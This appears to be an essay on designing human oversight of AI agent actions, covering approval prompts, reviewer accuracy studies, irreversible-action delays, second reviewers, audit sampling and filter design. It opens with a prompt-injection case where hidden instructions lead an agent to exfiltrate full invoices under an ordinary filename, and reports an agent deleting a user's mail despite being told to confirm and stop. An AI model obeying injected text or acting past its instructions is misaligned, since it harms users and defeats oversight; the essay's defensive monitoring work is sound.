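A reviewer can judge a request only by what the approval prompt shows. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename is ordinary. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file could tell that sending it breaks the user's rule.

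In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. They gave each volunteer one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
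| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the consequence seems to have helped further, but after adjustment the data were compatible with anything from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to four points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, the two fullest prompts did equally badly, with seven harmful approvals out of 30 each.

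Half the requests were harmful, so the volunteers had good reason to read carefully. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful, reviewers who refused 14% of harmless requests would hold up about 1,400 of them for each harmful one they saw. They would probably also stop spending half a minute on each request. Prompts like these are more useful when a filter has already narrowed the requests to a short list.

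The summary also depends on software that traces where each file came from. In a separate test, that software recognised 89% of the violations. A reviewer would get no help with the rest, and might be reassured by a summary that shows no problem. When Hossain and colleagues let the software block requests itself, the share of attacks that did damage fell from 43% to 5% for one agent. If a program can work out the consequence of an action, letting it block the action may be better than showing its findings to a reviewer who still approves a quarter of the harmful requests.

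Clearer displays can make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

Reviewing whole plans reduces the number of decisions even further, since one plan can replace hundreds of prompts. Users of Claude Code also reject plans far more often than prompts, but approving a plan only helps if the agent is made to follow it. Some participants in Salerno and colleagues' study described agents that did more than asked while staying inside the folders they were allowed to use. Software could enforce the plan as a temporary fixed limit on the agent's access. If the plan mentions one folder and one outside service, the agent would need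 new approval to touch anything else.

### Delays before irreversible actions

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. If a mail program keeps deleted messages for 30 days, a user in her position can still recover them.

Delaying permanent deletion helps because people can notice that data is missing while there is still time to restore it. Suppose people notice a missing file after three days on average, with the same chance of noticing each day. If the company waits a week before deleting files permanently, the chance that someone notices in time is 1 − e^(−7/3), or about 90%. For an old archive that people would miss after 60 days on average, the chance is only about 11%. A company should therefore set the delay according to how soon anyone would need the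 data.

Delaying an upload or a payment, however, helps only if the company uses the time for a check, such as asking the owner of a database whether she requested a copy. Nobody notices anything while the request waits, so without a check the thief still gets the data a day later. Some requests also cannot wait. At Penn Medicine, doctors found that a block on one drug combination delayed urgent treatment.

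Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should show whether the user could undo an action. This information would take almost no time to read and would help people save their attention for the few actions that can't be undone. It would have to be accurate, because if a prompt showed a deletion as recoverable when the backup had failed, a careless approval would be more likely.

### A second reviewer

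If two reviewers each miss 20% of harmful requests and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% will get past both. In practice, reviewers tend to find the same requests difficult, as Anthropic's testers and its automatic reviewer did. If the second reviewer misses half of what the first missed, 10% will get past both.

It also matters whether reviewers work one after the other. Suppose nine of 1,000 requests are harmful and one reviewer stops seven of them. A colleague who then checks her approvals sees two harmful requests among nearly 1,000, so prevalence falls from 0.9% to about 0.2%. The colleague also knows that the first reviewer approved them all. The pair can avoid both problems by reading every request independently, as radiologists do in many screening programmes, but this doubles the work.

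A second reviewer is most useful when she knows something the first does not. If a security analyst is reviewing an encrypted upload from the customer database to a rented server, another analyst would see the same upload, but the database's manager can say at once whether her team is supposed to be sending that data anywhere.

### What audits can measure

To find out how much harm gets through, a company can examine a random sample of approved requests. If the true rate of harm is *r*, the chance of finding none in *n* requests is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives

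*rn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

If auditors examine a random sample of *n* requests and find none harmful, they can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful requests is below about 3/*n*. For a sample of 1,000, that limit is about three in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, they would have to examine about 300,000 requests and find none harmful. At a minute each, that would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person.

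The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every harmful request they examine. If they recognise only a share *a*, they need to examine 3/(*ar*) requests, which is 375,000 when *a* is 80%. Auditors who read hundreds of thousands of harmless requests to find one theft face the same difficulties as the reviewers they are checking.

Planted items let the company estimate the miss rate much sooner, because it knows where they are. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted items, their miss rate is about 20%, with a plausible range from 13% to 29%. If they catch all 100, the same 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about 3%. These results don't measure how often real harm occurs, and they apply only to harms like the planted ones. For example, a reviewer who catches every fake upload to an unfamiliar server may miss an upload to a familiar provider.

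Random audits can in principle find kinds of harm that nobody predicted, but they need enormous samples when harm is rare. They are much better at measuring false alarms, since a sample of 200 blocked requests gives a fairly good estimate of how many were harmless. Auditors can improve their odds of finding misses by sampling requests that came close to triggering an alarm, as banks do, but this may not catch a thief whose requests look exactly like the nightly backup.

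### A design for 100,000 requests a day

Suppose a large company has 100,000 outbound requests a day, of which ten are harmful. That is a much higher rate than at the company in earlier examples, but reviewers who read every request would still see only one harmful request in 10,000. The company installs a filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags about 1% of harmless requests. It then adds 50 planted items to the flagged requests.

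| Group of requests | Number | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% |
| Passed by the filter | 99,000 | 1 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the filter | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| Flagged, with planted items | 1,050 | 59, of which 50 planted | 5.6% |

The filter makes harmful requests 90 times as common in the reviewers' queue, and the planted items raise their apparent frequency about sixfold on top of that. Reading the queue takes 17.5 hours at a minute per item. Five people could each do seven half-hour sessions, with other work in between. A reviewer would see one or two planted items in each session of 30 requests, and a real harmful request about once every four sessions.

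The planted items should raise detection somewhat. In Becker and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, planted items raised the hit rate for real targets from 68% to about 76%. If the company's reviewers improved as much, they would stop 6.8 of the nine harmful requests a day instead of 6.1. Whether that is worth 50 extra minutes of reading depends partly on false alarms, because each percentage point added to the reviewers' false alarm rate would block about ten more legitimate requests a day.

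The company could also use the planted items to estimate its reviewers' detection rate. If the rate is near 75%, one day's items would give an estimate accurate to within about 12 percentage points, and five days' items would give one accurate to within about five. After a month, the company could compare detection in the first and last reviewing spells of the day. If detection fell sharply between them, shorter spells would be worth trying. If it was low from the start, the company would do better to improve the prompts or the training.

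As at airports, the planted items have to be realistic and varied, or reviewers will learn to recognise them. The company also has to make sure planted uploads are never sent.

### The request that the filter missed

Planted items, rest breaks, clearer prompts and a second reader for flagged requests can't help catch a harmful request that the filter passes, because no reviewer sees it. Suppose a thief is copying a 50-gigabyte customer database over 76 nights, about 660 megabytes at a time, to an account he has opened with the company's own backup provider. Each upload looks like part of the backup, so the filter clears it.

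| Additional measure | What it does about the upload |
|---|---|
| Planting disguised uploads before the filter | Reveals the weakness if one of the disguises is similar |
| Auditing 1,000 passed requests a day at random | Has about a 1% chance of drawing the upload on a given night, and 54% over all 76 |
| Permitting only the backup provider | Nothing, because the thief uses the same provider |
| Permitting only the company's own account there | Blocks the first upload |
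| Capping new accounts at 100 megabytes a day | Slows the theft to 500 days |
| Holding the first upload to any new account until the data's owner confirms it | Stops the theft if the owner checks properly |

At a minute per request, the random audit takes nearly 17 hours a day, almost as much time as all the other reviewing. Its chance of catching the upload is also lower than 54% if auditors sometimes fail to recognise it. Mixing the audited requests into the main queue would make them harder to neglect, but would cut the apparent prevalence there from 5.6% to 2.9%.

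Restricting uploads to the company's own account is the cheapest measure that works by itself. To enforce it, the inspection device must decrypt enough of the traffic to identify the receiving account, and block anything it cannot read.

The rule fails if an employee steals the data by logging in to the company's own storage account and copying it from there, because that transfer never crosses the company's network. The company would have to set a separate limit at the storage provider, such as letting the backup program add files but not letting any single employee download them.
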